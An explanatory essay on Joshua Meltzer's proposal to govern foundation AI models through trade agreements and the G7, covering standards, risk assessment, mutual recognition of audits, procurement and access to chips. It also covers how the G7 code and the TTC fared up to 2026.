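# Joshua Meltzer's proposal to govern foundation AI models through trade agreements

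## What did Meltzer propose, and why through trade policy?

In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, Joshua P. Meltzer (2023), a trade scholar at the Brookings Institution in Washington, proposed that governments coordinate their rules for foundation models by writing AI commitments into their trade agreements. They would work out those commitments in economic forums they already belong to, such as the G7. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Several other writers that year wanted new international bodies to coordinate the rules. Meltzer published the report on 16 November 2023, about two weeks after the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

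Brookings discloses in the report that IBM and google.org, Google's charitable arm, support its Global Economy and Development programme, where Meltzer works. Meta, PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs also donate to Brookings. Some of these companies build foundation models, and parts of the proposal would suit them, such as rules that vary less between countries and treaty clauses that keep governments from obtaining source code. Brookings states that the conclusions are the author's alone. Meltzer had also held several of these views for years, which is some evidence that the donors did not shape them.

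### Where the idea came from

In his 2018 Brookings paper, *The impact of artificial intelligence on international trade*, Meltzer examined how trade law could help AI developers. He argued that laws keeping data inside a country (data localisation) make speech-recognition systems worse, because developers need recordings of local slang and intonation. These laws hurt small countries most, since the United States and China have enough people to supply the data at home. He also treated demands for source code as a trade barrier and welcomed treaty commitments to base national standards on international ones. He said little about how governments should regulate AI itself.

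That question arose in the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), a dialogue that Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to Encompass' profile *Josh Meltzer*, Meltzer leads it with Cameron Kerry, and it brings together AI experts and officials from the US, the EU, Canada, the UK, Singapore, Japan and Australia. In *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) pointed to a gap in World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), members are expected to base technical rules on international standards, but the agreement covers only goods, and companies sell much of their AI as a service. They recommended extending the rule to services, first in agreements between a few countries and eventually in the WTO. They also listed "an AI trade agreement" as a topic for later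 meetings.

Meltzer's 2023 report describes much of what such an agreement might contain. He drew on a companion article about foundation models and trade in Asia, published the same month in the *Asian Economic Policy Review*, for the report's survey of existing commitments.

### What trade treaties already contained

A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more states lower trade barriers between them and accept common rules. FTAs now cover much more than tariffs. The UK government's memorandum on the *UK New Zealand Free Trade Agreement* (2022) lists services, investment, digital trade, intellectual property, government procurement and the environment. A digital economy agreement (DEA) covers only digital trade and cooperation on digital policy. It can stand alone or attach to an FTA. The DEA between the UK and Singapore forms an "integral part" of their existing FTA,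 according to the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*.

Some provisions of such a treaty are not binding, and none bind until the treaty is in force. The agreement in principle that settled the main points of the FTA between New Zealand and the UK created no legal obligations, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand-UK Free Trade Agreement*. The two governments signed the treaty on 28 February 2022, and it took effect on 31 May 2023, according to the UK government's *UK New Zealand Free Trade Agreement* (2023).

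How strongly a clause binds the parties also depends on its verb. Under the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), each party "shall" keep a public website with the text of the agreement, whereas the parties "may" pursue cooperation through memoranda and joint projects. A government would therefore breach the treaty by taking down its website but not, at least under that paragraph, by never starting a joint project. A best-endeavour clause, in which the parties promise to try, falls between the two. Finally, a firm duty can be enforced only if another party can take a breach to a dispute panel and no exception excuses it.

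By these tests, the strongest commitments Meltzer found were about data and software. In the CPTPP (a trade pact among Pacific-rim countries) and the USMCA (between the United States, Mexico and Canada), governments agreed to let data cross borders and not to require local storage. They kept an exception for legitimate public aims, modelled on the one in the WTO's services agreement. The exception in RCEP, an Asian-Pacific pact that includes China, is instead modelled on the WTO's national security clause, and Meltzer thinks it gives governments much more freedom to restrict data.

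The CPTPP, the USMCA and the DEA between Australia and Singapore also bar governments from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition of letting it into the market. The USMCA still lets regulators and courts require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case. There is disagreement over whether this exception is enough for overseeing AI.

None of these rules is specific to AI. The clauses that do name AI commit the parties to much less. Meltzer singles out three agreements:

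- **The New Zealand-UK FTA**, which he thinks went furthest. The parties agreed to take account of international principles when they design AI governance, to regulate according to risk, and to cooperate on enforcement, cross-border research and algorithmic transparency.
- **The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)** between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. The parties will "endeavor" to promote ethical governance frameworks for AI and will consider principles such as explainability and fairness.
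- **The Australia-Singapore DEA.** The parties agreed to share research and industry practice, to work together on governance frameworks, and to take part in regional and international work on AI standards.

A government could probably honour all of this without changing its AI law. The three texts also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their drafters were almost certainly not thinking of today's foundation models.

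### Why cooperate, and how

Meltzer expects governments to regulate AI at home first, each in its own way. He gives four reasons for cooperating all the same:

- Governments need common principles for responsible AI that take foundation models into account.
- One country's rules can raise the cost of developing and using AI in other countries, and can even add to the risk there.
- Regulators are running different experiments and should learn from each other's results.
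- The most advanced models cost so much to build and run that few companies or governments can afford them, so cooperation should widen access to research and computing power.

Trade law bears most directly on the cost of divergent rules. Kerry and colleagues explained in 2021 that a firm facing different regimes may have to build a different version of its model for each market, and that small firms feel this expense most. Trade negotiators have spent decades on barriers of this kind. They are also familiar with barriers to chips and cloud services, which make computing power harder to get. But officials can develop shared principles and exchange experience without a treaty.

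Meltzer's mechanism therefore has two tiers. In the first, governments can compare approaches and test forms of cooperation in forums such as the G7, the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), while industry-led standards bodies such as ISO/IEC write voluntary technical and management standards. In the second, governments turn the usable results into commitments by including them in free trade agreements (FTAs) or digital economy agreements (DEAs).

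In July 2023, large technology companies made voluntary promises at the White House about testing their models and reporting the results. The G7 built on those promises in its own code of conduct that October. Meltzer would have trade agreements adopt the code and make some of its voluntary steps binding.

Meltzer does not expect the WTO to do this work, because rivalry over AI would stall any forum with such a broad membership. Smaller groups can make progress, and he sees an advantage in having many of them, because countries can combine as they like and change the agenda quickly. He acknowledges that some governments are excluded, groups duplicate each other's work, and progress in one forum fails to reach the next. Writing results into treaties would help carry progress between forums but would do little for the excluded governments.

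Speed is a harder problem. Even after it was signed, the New Zealand-UK FTA took fifteen months to enter into force. Meltzer's design partly addresses this by leaving experimentation to forums where governments can change course easily. But a rule is difficult to revise once it is in a treaty, and he does not discuss how the parties would update a commitment that newer models had made outdated.

### Two alternatives from 2023

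Meltzer knew of the calls for new international organisations but chose what he called a narrower question, because much of what advocates of new bodies wanted was already being done, or could be done, in existing forums and through a more active trade policy. For example, he noted that people were calling for AI standards to be developed when ISO/IEC was already developing them.

The writers Meltzer had in mind include Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, whose *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups functions that might be needed internationally into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the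 technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety work.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ho and colleagues left open whether new or existing bodies should fill these roles. When they reviewed existing bodies, they found early standard-setting by ISO/IEC, but little support for putting standards into practice and little oversight or certification. So Meltzer's example comes from standard-setting, the function that existing bodies covered best. His ideas on audits and on recognising other countries' tests would fill some of the gap, but no one in his scheme would check whether a country enforces its AI rules unless another party brought a trade complaint.

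*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds its proposal around that check. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for having adequate AI rules and the capacity to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could withhold exports such as specialised chips. Applying these restrictions could be a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks the rules normally takes political effort that each state would rather leave to others, but under this scheme states would punish by default and would have to make an effort not to.

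Trager and colleagues cite aviation as a model, because the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of international safety standards. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this has prevented.

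Trager and colleagues think that, on the whole, trade law would allow such bans. WTO rules permit measures necessary to protect life and health, as well as measures for essential security. A WTO panel would weigh how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect a ban that follows agreed international standards to pass if it works, but it might not work, since they acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

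Both proposals use trade as an incentive. Meltzer offers easier trade to countries that align their rules, so a country that declines mostly forgoes a convenience. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, it would lose access to the market, which is a far stronger reason to join, provided that the large economies are willing to shut out one another's products. Trager and colleagues also describe a milder variant, close to Meltzer's proposal, in which a club of aligned states sets stricter rules for itself, for example through trade agreements. They expect such a club to be quicker to set up but to have less legitimacy with everyone outside it.

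Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) later judged some fragmentation inevitable because the United States, the EU and China approach digital regulation so differently. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) again argued for expanding distributed cooperation rather than consolidating it.

### Which risks he covers

The risks that Meltzer wants cooperation to address are mostly those of language models in everyday use:

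- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, as when a model works less well for people who write in dialect
- threats to security and privacy, including bomb-making instructions, leaked personal data and more convincing phishing emails
- misinformation, both the model's own errors and deliberate campaigns
- overconfidence in the answers of a system that seems human
- results that nobody can explain or interpret
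- the difficulty of measuring risk and assigning liability when one company builds a model and another puts it to use
- copyright infringement

He matches these with possible treaty commitments, except for overconfidence, which has no entry of its own in his table.

Meltzer leaves out alignment (making an AI system's goals agree with human ones), particularly for superhuman AI, as well as national security uses of AI and the related cybersecurity problems. He explains this in two sentences, saying that other forums are discussing these matters and that the G7 and the TTC "may not be well suited" to them. Five years earlier, in 2018, he had instead set general AI aside because he thought it lay in the distant future.

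The omission makes the comparison with the rival plans a little unfair to both sides. Trager and colleagues designed their plan for models that could endanger public safety, and it would have countries license the training of any model above a set amount of computation. Meltzer never claims that a trade agreement could contain the danger from such models.

China is the other large omission. Meltzer ranks it second only to the United States in AI, but says how to involve it is an important question beyond his scope. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the TTC, and takes no part in the OECD's work on AI. The 2021 FCAI report was more definite. It recommended encouraging China to take part in international standard-setting, while agreeing on consequences for any attempt to use the standards bodies to stall. Those bodies are the main part of Meltzer's mechanism that includes China.

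## Which new commitments would trade agreements contain, and how would each work?

Meltzer would also have trade agreements include a promise to base AI rules on international standards. His table matches commitments to six kinds of risk, and this promise appears against four of them. Like most of his proposals, it extends a duty in existing trade law to AI.

### Basing AI rules on international standards

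The commitment on standards would follow Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which requires members to justify departing from a relevant international standard. This lets manufacturers design for one specification and adjust it for a few markets.

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, a restriction Kerry and colleagues criticised in 2021, so the same AI can fall under different trade rules depending on how it is supplied. If a hospital imports a scanner with AI inside it, the importing country's technical rules for the scanner fall under the TBT Agreement. If the hospital sends its scans to the same AI on a foreign server through an application programming interface (API), it is buying a service, and the WTO's services agreement contains no duty of comparable strength.

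Meltzer would close the gap with a clause in FTAs and DEAs that also covers services. Governments could adapt a standard to local needs, and a rule that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the trade agreement. The parties would also have to agree on whose standards count. He points to the TBT Agreement's test, which requires a standards body to work by consensus and be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO and IEC are the obvious candidates. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, would fail the test because their members are the national bodies of 34 countries in and around Europe.

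The clause's main weakness is that it lets governments set aside international standards they consider unfit for their purposes. Meltzer warns that the EU's standards bodies might do so. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and needs a risk-management standard that protects fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk, addresses how an organisation manages risk according to its own priorities. A bank could follow such a standard and still treat wrongly refused loans as a minor risk because it loses little money from them, even though they seriously harm the applicants.

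The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, draws the same distinction between existing international standards, which tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and standards for the Act, which must protect individuals. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that went out for comment in May 2026, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. The JRC still thought that ISO/IEC's planned work on transparency could serve as a solid foundation, and that some of ISO/IEC's existing security controls would apply to AI.

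To stop governments from using this freedom for protectionism, Meltzer would also require an open domestic standards process that lets anyone affected comment and makes regulators give reasons for their decisions. The EU might have difficulty meeting that duty. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if it does well in the consultation round, with comments from that round left for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and the consultation remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The European Ombudsman has also dealt with a complaint about AI standard-setting, from a complainant who had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the two bodies and the mix of experts on their AI committee.

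They are in a hurry because companies need the standards to comply with the Act. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirements. The first such standard, EN 18286, sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

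Most of the other standards are unfinished. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, also reached consultation in May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. The European AI committee has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Partly because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

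A treaty duty to use international standards would also do little until suitable standards exist. In 2024 the JRC found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC left out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The duty would therefore probably be more useful for products with a defined use than for the foundation models Meltzer wants to govern.

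### Basing AI rules on a risk assessment

Many governments say that their AI rules are or will be "risk-based", but Meltzer thinks they still need to agree on what that means. He would borrow a duty from Article 5 of the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to base food-safety and animal- and plant-health measures on an assessment of the risk, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Governments can still decide how much risk to tolerate. A country can choose to keep out a cattle disease entirely, but it must show that the imports it bans could carry the disease.

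For AI, governments would likewise base regulation on a risk assessment and specify the risks assessed. They would also explain any approach that restricted AI more than their chosen risk tolerance required. Meltzer cites Article 5.5 of the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* as the model for this last duty, but the rule is in Article 5.6. It is also stricter than his version, because it forbids unnecessarily restrictive measures and he asks only for an explanation. Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection they demand in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or disguised trade barriers. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also treats the two as separate obligations in its training course.

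Such a duty could be a problem for a government that wants to act before it has enough evidence. Suppose it wants to keep AI tutors out of primary schools until it knows how they affect children's reading. Under Article 5.1 alone, a trading partner could object that no assessment yet shows a risk. But Article 5.7, which Meltzer does not mention, lets a government act provisionally on the available information when the scientific evidence is insufficient (Lang 2008, *SPS Provisional Measures*). The government must then look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In this example, it could suspend the tutors while it studied their effects.

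How much room this leaves depends on when evidence counts as insufficient. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* lists the timing of provisional measures among the questions that the treaty text does not clearly answer. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on imported apples, the WTO's Appellate Body held that scientific uncertainty alone does not make evidence insufficient. That distinction would be hard to apply to AI. Researchers may have studied last year's model thoroughly and the new one hardly at all, so the parties could argue over whether the evidence is sufficient. By the time a government completes its review, the developer may have replaced the model again. An SPS-style clause would make precaution slower and more expensive even with a provision like Article 5.7, and could prevent much of it without one.

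Meltzer also suggests that treaties name the AI Risk Management Framework as an agreed tool. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this voluntary guide in January 2023 to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. Meltzer thinks it is a strong candidate for linking different countries' rules because it refers to international standards. But the SPS duty falls on governments, and a company's assessment of its own product does not show whether a whole class of products needs regulating.

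The framework also belongs to one government, the United States. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Misinformation and discrimination are two of the risks in Meltzer's table. A treaty could specify the 2023 edition, which would gradually go out of date, or the latest edition, which would let the United States change the framework without asking the other parties.

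### Recognising tests and audits

Even when two countries have similar rules, a seller may have to prove compliance twice. In a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), the importing country accepts tests or certificates from approved bodies in the exporting country. Those bodies still apply the importing country's rules, so an MRA removes a duplicate procedure without changing how the two countries' rules differ.

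Meltzer proposes that trade agreements commit governments to mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) for AI, and that these MRAs also cover audits. An auditor might examine the developer's organisation, the model and its training data, or the finished application after release. Countries can accept each other's audits only if they agree on who qualifies as an auditor and what the report must contain. He hopes ISO/IEC standards will define both. Existing treaties require much less. In the Digital Economy Agreement between Australia and Singapore, the parties only "endeavor" to exchange information that would make such assessments easier.

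The EU's AI Act allows for mutual recognition agreements (MRAs). Under Article 39, a foreign body can do the work of an EU "notified body" (an independent assessor designated by a member state) if its country has an agreement with the EU. Under Recital 127, the Commission should pursue such agreements, in line with the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement.

Many systems, however, would have no certificate to recognise. Under *Article 43* of the Act, providers assess their own systems through "internal control" for most of the uses listed as high-risk, including hiring, education and law enforcement, although Meltzer wrote as if the Act required outside assessment of high-risk systems in general. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and some AI in products that already need outside assessment, and the European Commission can extend their role later. Meltzer found that US regulators,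 too, concentrated on checking companies' self-assessments after the fact. MRAs would therefore work best for AI in products such as medical devices and cars, which are his own examples.

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) contains a broader tool that Meltzer does not take up. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept a different foreign measure as equivalent if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that it gives the same protection. In an AI version, countries would recognise each other's rules as well as each other's tests, and this could work where companies assess themselves. But showing that two laws protect job applicants equally well is harder than showing that two ways of treating meat kill the same bacteria.

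### Government purchasing

Meltzer would have governments agree to base their AI contracts on international standards and not to discriminate against foreign suppliers. Governments buy a great deal of software, and they can set conditions on those purchases without passing a new AI law. Procurement chapters such as the one in the New Zealand-UK free trade agreement offer a model for the non-discrimination rule. Meltzer says contracts could also spread the G7's code of conduct.

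Suppliers that want public contracts would then have a reason to meet the standards, and might find it simpler to sell the same version of their product to private customers. However, the commitment would have the same gaps as the standards. Procurement chapters also usually cover only listed agencies and contracts above a certain value, so many purchases by schools or town councils could fall outside the commitment.

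### Chips, cloud services and data

Other commitments would widen access to AI by having governments lower barriers to hardware, cloud computing, data, AI services and goods that contain AI. Meltzer cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train AI models had grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. In a survey of 450 industry professionals in the United States and Europe, computing power had overtaken data as the main obstacle to AI development.

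Trade agreements already lower some barriers. Governments participating in the WTO's Information Technology Agreements cut tariffs on technology products, and newer treaties limit data localisation. Meltzer cites remaining barriers such as Turkey's ban on public institutions using cloud services and South Korea's security requirements for cloud providers.

Importing countries impose all of these barriers. For advanced chips, the exporter's controls may be a bigger obstacle. Earlier in the report, Meltzer describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but he does not return to the subject in his recommendations. Since trade agreements generally let governments restrict exports to protect their essential security, a commitment on hardware would probably leave such controls in place. It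 would mainly help countries that the United States was already willing to supply.

The US government has since restricted exports of the models themselves. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* criticises it for blindsiding its allies and trading partners, and urges it to work with them. It also points to the Pax Silica declaration, in which 24 governments pledged to cooperate on secure AI supply chains. That cooperation covers much of what Meltzer wanted for hardware, but it rests on a political declaration and is limited to chosen partners.

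rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* proposes that the United States negotiate with its allies for access to training data. It concedes that nobody has tried this specifically for training AI, although existing treaties protect data flows in general.

Meltzer's proposals on how developers manage their data are less demanding. Governments would share good practice on documenting data sets and on opening data and algorithms to scrutiny, and trade agreements could cite an OECD declaration on government access to personal data. On copyright, governments would only tell each other how their laws were developing. Existing copyright treaties do not specifically address whether developers may train on protected works or who owns a model's output, so there was not yet a common rule to include in trade agreements.

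### A worked example

In this invented example, a small company builds a résumé-screening service on another developer's foundation model and sells the service by API in ten countries, including its own. Each country requires an independent assessment that costs $40,000. Half of that pays for work that would be the same anywhere, such as documenting the system, and half pays for checks against local rules.

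| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate national assessments | 10 × $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Recognition, but ten different sets of rules | $20,000 + 10 × $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Recognition and one shared standard | 1 × $40,000 | $40,000 |

Recognition alone removes less than half the cost. The company can get down to a single assessment only if the ten governments also base their rules on the same standard.

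The company's home country would need nine bilateral MRAs to cover the company's other markets. Giving companies from all ten countries the same access would require one agreement for each pair of countries, or 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45, and an eleventh country would add ten more. A single agreement among all ten would avoid this, but every government would have to trust every other country's assessors.

Different commitments would apply as the company went about its business, and each could fail:

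| Step | Commitment | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés travel to the company's server abroad | Free flow of data | A government restricts transfers to protect applicants' privacy |
| Each government writes rules for hiring software | TBT-style clause, extended to services | A government finds the international standard unfit to protect applicants' rights |
| One government suspends automated screening | SPS-style clause | The parties dispute whether the evidence is thin enough for a provisional ban |
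| The company proves that it complies | MRA | A country with the EU's system lets the company assess itself, so there is no independent certificate for the others to accept |
| A regulator orders an audit after a complaint | Recognition of foreign audits | The auditor needs information that only the foundation model's developer has |
| A labour ministry wants to buy the service | Procurement clause | The treaty does not cover that ministry or a contract of that size |

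Even if every clause worked, one assessment might not be enough. A test showing that the service treats men and women equally on Chilean résumés is weak evidence about Norwegian ones, because the language, schools and typical careers differ. An appliance's electrical safety test, by contrast, is usually good evidence in another country with the same voltage. The Norwegian regulator would have good reason to require a local test of the service even under an identical standard, so the company would probably pay between $40,000 and $220,000.

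## What part did he give the G7, the OECD and other forums, and have they played it?

Meltzer expected much of the content of his AI trade commitments to come from forums where governments make no binding commitments, above all the G7. The OECD now runs a system for companies to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct. But the G7's leaders did not mention the code in their 2026 summit texts, and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which Meltzer also counted on, seems to no longer play a role in AI policy.

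### How he ranked the forums

In 2023 Meltzer called the G7 "the most likely place for effective discussions on AI". It had discussed AI since 2016, and its members had most of the computing power, technology companies and skilled researchers. The group is small, but each year's host invites other countries, and the European Commission and the OECD attend.

Meltzer thought the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) could move faster and go into more detail because it had only two parties and concentrated on technology. In December 2022, the United States and the EU agreed on a joint plan to develop shared definitions of key terms, support international standards and track AI risks. The following May, they published a list of 65 AI terms, including "synthetic data" and "human-centric AI". This groundwork is slow, but regulators can hardly accept each other's tests of a model's accuracy if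 they define "accuracy" differently. Meltzer also thought that an agreement between two parties would have little global reach, and that limiting participation to governments would make the TTC less relevant.

Meltzer names the OECD as a key forum but gives it no section of its own, and he presents it mostly as a source of texts that others use. One such text is the OECD's AI principles, whose history Kerry and colleagues, including Meltzer, traced in 2025. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016. The G7 provided the political push but passed the work to the OECD, which had the permanent staff to do it and adopted the principles in 2019. Now 44 countries adhere to them, and the G20 has based a policy declaration on them.

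Meltzer expected no more from the G20 than from the WTO, because of rivalry with China and Russia's presence. The G20 could still endorse principles that a group of friendlier countries had already written.

Relying on many forums can duplicate work and keep results from spreading, and both problems were already visible in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The TTC had brought US and European standards bodies together to work out how to measure whether AI is trustworthy. Meltzer worried that its small membership would limit the effect of this work, so he suggested starting similar efforts in the G7. That would spread the results by duplicating some of the work.

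### From a White House promise to a treaty duty

The disclosure rules are the easiest way to understand Meltzer's mechanism. In the White House promises of July 2023, companies agreed to publish their safety procedures and their "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and to share information about emerging risks with each other and with governments. The G7 based its code on these promises that October. By early 2025, according to Kerry and colleagues, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting the code, but it was still voluntary.

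Meltzer wanted trade agreements to make the steps on disclosure and information sharing binding. The parties would also agree on what developers must report and in what form, so that reports from different countries could be compared.

However, a treaty binds states, and the code is addressed to developers. Meltzer's model was the transparency clause in modern trade agreements, under which governments let the public comment on draft regulations and answer the comments in writing. A government can do that by itself, but it can't publish a company's test results unless the company volunteers them or a law compels the company to disclose them. Each party would therefore have to promise to require disclosure, and pass a law if it had none. Meltzer does not discuss this step.

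Meltzer's clause would be hardest to implement in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but the arrangement is voluntary and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. A California law, SB 53, has public reporting provisions for four categories of risk, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) that also describes the order. A US government that signed the clause would probably need Congress to pass something like the California law for the whole country. The EU would have less to do, since its AI Act already contains transparency obligations.

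Trade agreements can sometimes put pressure on individual companies. The USMCA lets the United States and Canada complain about labour violations at a particular Mexican workplace and put tariffs on its products if the problem continues. The United States had used this procedure 32 times by early 2025, mainly against car-industry businesses, and was satisfied with the outcome in almost all the cases, according to Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2025* (2025). But tariffs would be a poor threat against the developer of a model that customers use over the internet, because nothing passes through customs. An AI version would need a different penalty, such as suspending the developer's access to the market.

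Meltzer also suggested elevating a second existing text, the OECD's December 2022 declaration on when governments may obtain personal data from companies for law enforcement and national security. Trade agreements would cite it as a shared understanding of the terms of access. Disputes over such access had already disrupted transatlantic trade. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, over the US government's access to the data. This proposal avoids the difficulty above because the governments that signed would be limiting their own conduct, so they could comply without first having to regulate anyone else. But a citation alone would limit them only weakly, and a treaty's security exception might exempt the cases that matter most.

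### What became of the code

In 2024 the OECD piloted a framework for companies to report how they apply the code, and launched it in 2025. It largely settles what developers should report and in what form, which Meltzer had wanted trade agreements to do, but companies can still decline to report.

The framework has become a reference point for other rules. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), another FCAI briefing, discusses it as an "anchor" on which other instruments build, and notes that it can connect to the AI Act's transparency obligations. Participants in the FCAI's April 2026 dialogue also wanted maps between national frameworks, the G7 code and the main international standards. A company that complied with one could then see how much of the others it had already satisfied. This would bring, without a treaty, some of the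 savings Meltzer sought from trade agreements.

The framework seems to have done less to show outsiders what happens inside the companies. At the FCAI's July 2026 dialogue, participants complained that outsiders could see little of how leading developers manage risk internally, beyond their published safety frameworks and the "model cards" that describe each model. They suggested separating what the public should know from what only evaluators and institutions should receive. Developers are unlikely to publish the second kind of information, so better reporting forms will not be enough to obtain it.

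Officials updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. A month later, at the summit in Évian, France, the leaders' texts did not mention the process that had produced the code. The leaders adopted nine declarations, as Tanner and colleagues describe in their August briefing. One, on protecting children online, called for AI systems suited to the user's age, joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, and a move from separate national rules towards an interoperable framework. On this one subject, the leaders came close to what Meltzer had hoped the G7 would do for AI in general.

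The G7 invited non-members to its Évian summit, including Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, according to AP's *The Latest* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also attended a working lunch on deploying AI safely and quickly.

The summit also exposed a problem with Meltzer's main reason for choosing the G7, which was that its members have a great deal of computing power. Most of that power belongs to the United States. According to a UN scientific panel, the US has roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, including the other six G7 members. The week before the summit, the US government had barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company responded by suspending the models for every customer. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek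 checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. Meltzer had imagined G7 members aligning their rules as rough equals, but at Évian several members were worried about whether the United States would let them use the technology.

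### The fate of the TTC

The TTC met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. That autumn it was "in a holding pattern" until the US presidential election, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, which Meltzer wrote with the technology analyst Paul Triolo. The FCAI's August 2026 briefing covers American and European AI policy and a summer of international meetings, but does not mention the TTC. The TTC may still formally exist, but it probably no longer plays the role Meltzer gave it.

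Some cooperation between the United States and the EU has moved to Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that the EU joined in June 2026. But several participants in the FCAI's July dialogue questioned what Pax Silica offered without a public framework or roadmap. Many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

### A network or a central body?

After 2023 Meltzer wrote less about treaties and more about how the various forums fit together. In a 2024 essay for the Hinrich Foundation, he argued for a "distributed and iterative" system. He rejected the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model because AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, and because he thought it was developing too fast for the bureaucracy and politics of multilateral institutions. He thought a few governments could deal with the risks of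 foundation models, but spreading the benefits would take many more. He also returned to the question of involving China, which he had set aside in 2023, and suggested that governments could start with narrow shared interests, such as the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

Meltzer and Triolo then discussed the AI safety institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to link these institutes, and 16 companies had promised to define "intolerable" risks and not to release models that exceeded their thresholds. Meltzer and Triolo noted that the White House promises and the code had no such thresholds. They also wrote that changes in US law would probably affect whether the voluntary promises became binding, and cited a California safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. Making the promises binding through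 US law is a more plausible route than the one Meltzer proposed in 2023, and California took it when it passed SB 53.

In 2023, Meltzer listed duplicated work among the drawbacks of having many forums. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, he, Kerry and their colleagues later treated some duplication as useful, because governments can try several approaches and see which succeed. They compared AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one fails.

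The comparison is imperfect because one internet route can replace another that carries the same data, but a meeting of safety institutes cannot replace a trade negotiation. Many of the forums also depend on the United States. The TTC stalled pending an American election, and the G7 would lose most of its computing power without the United States.

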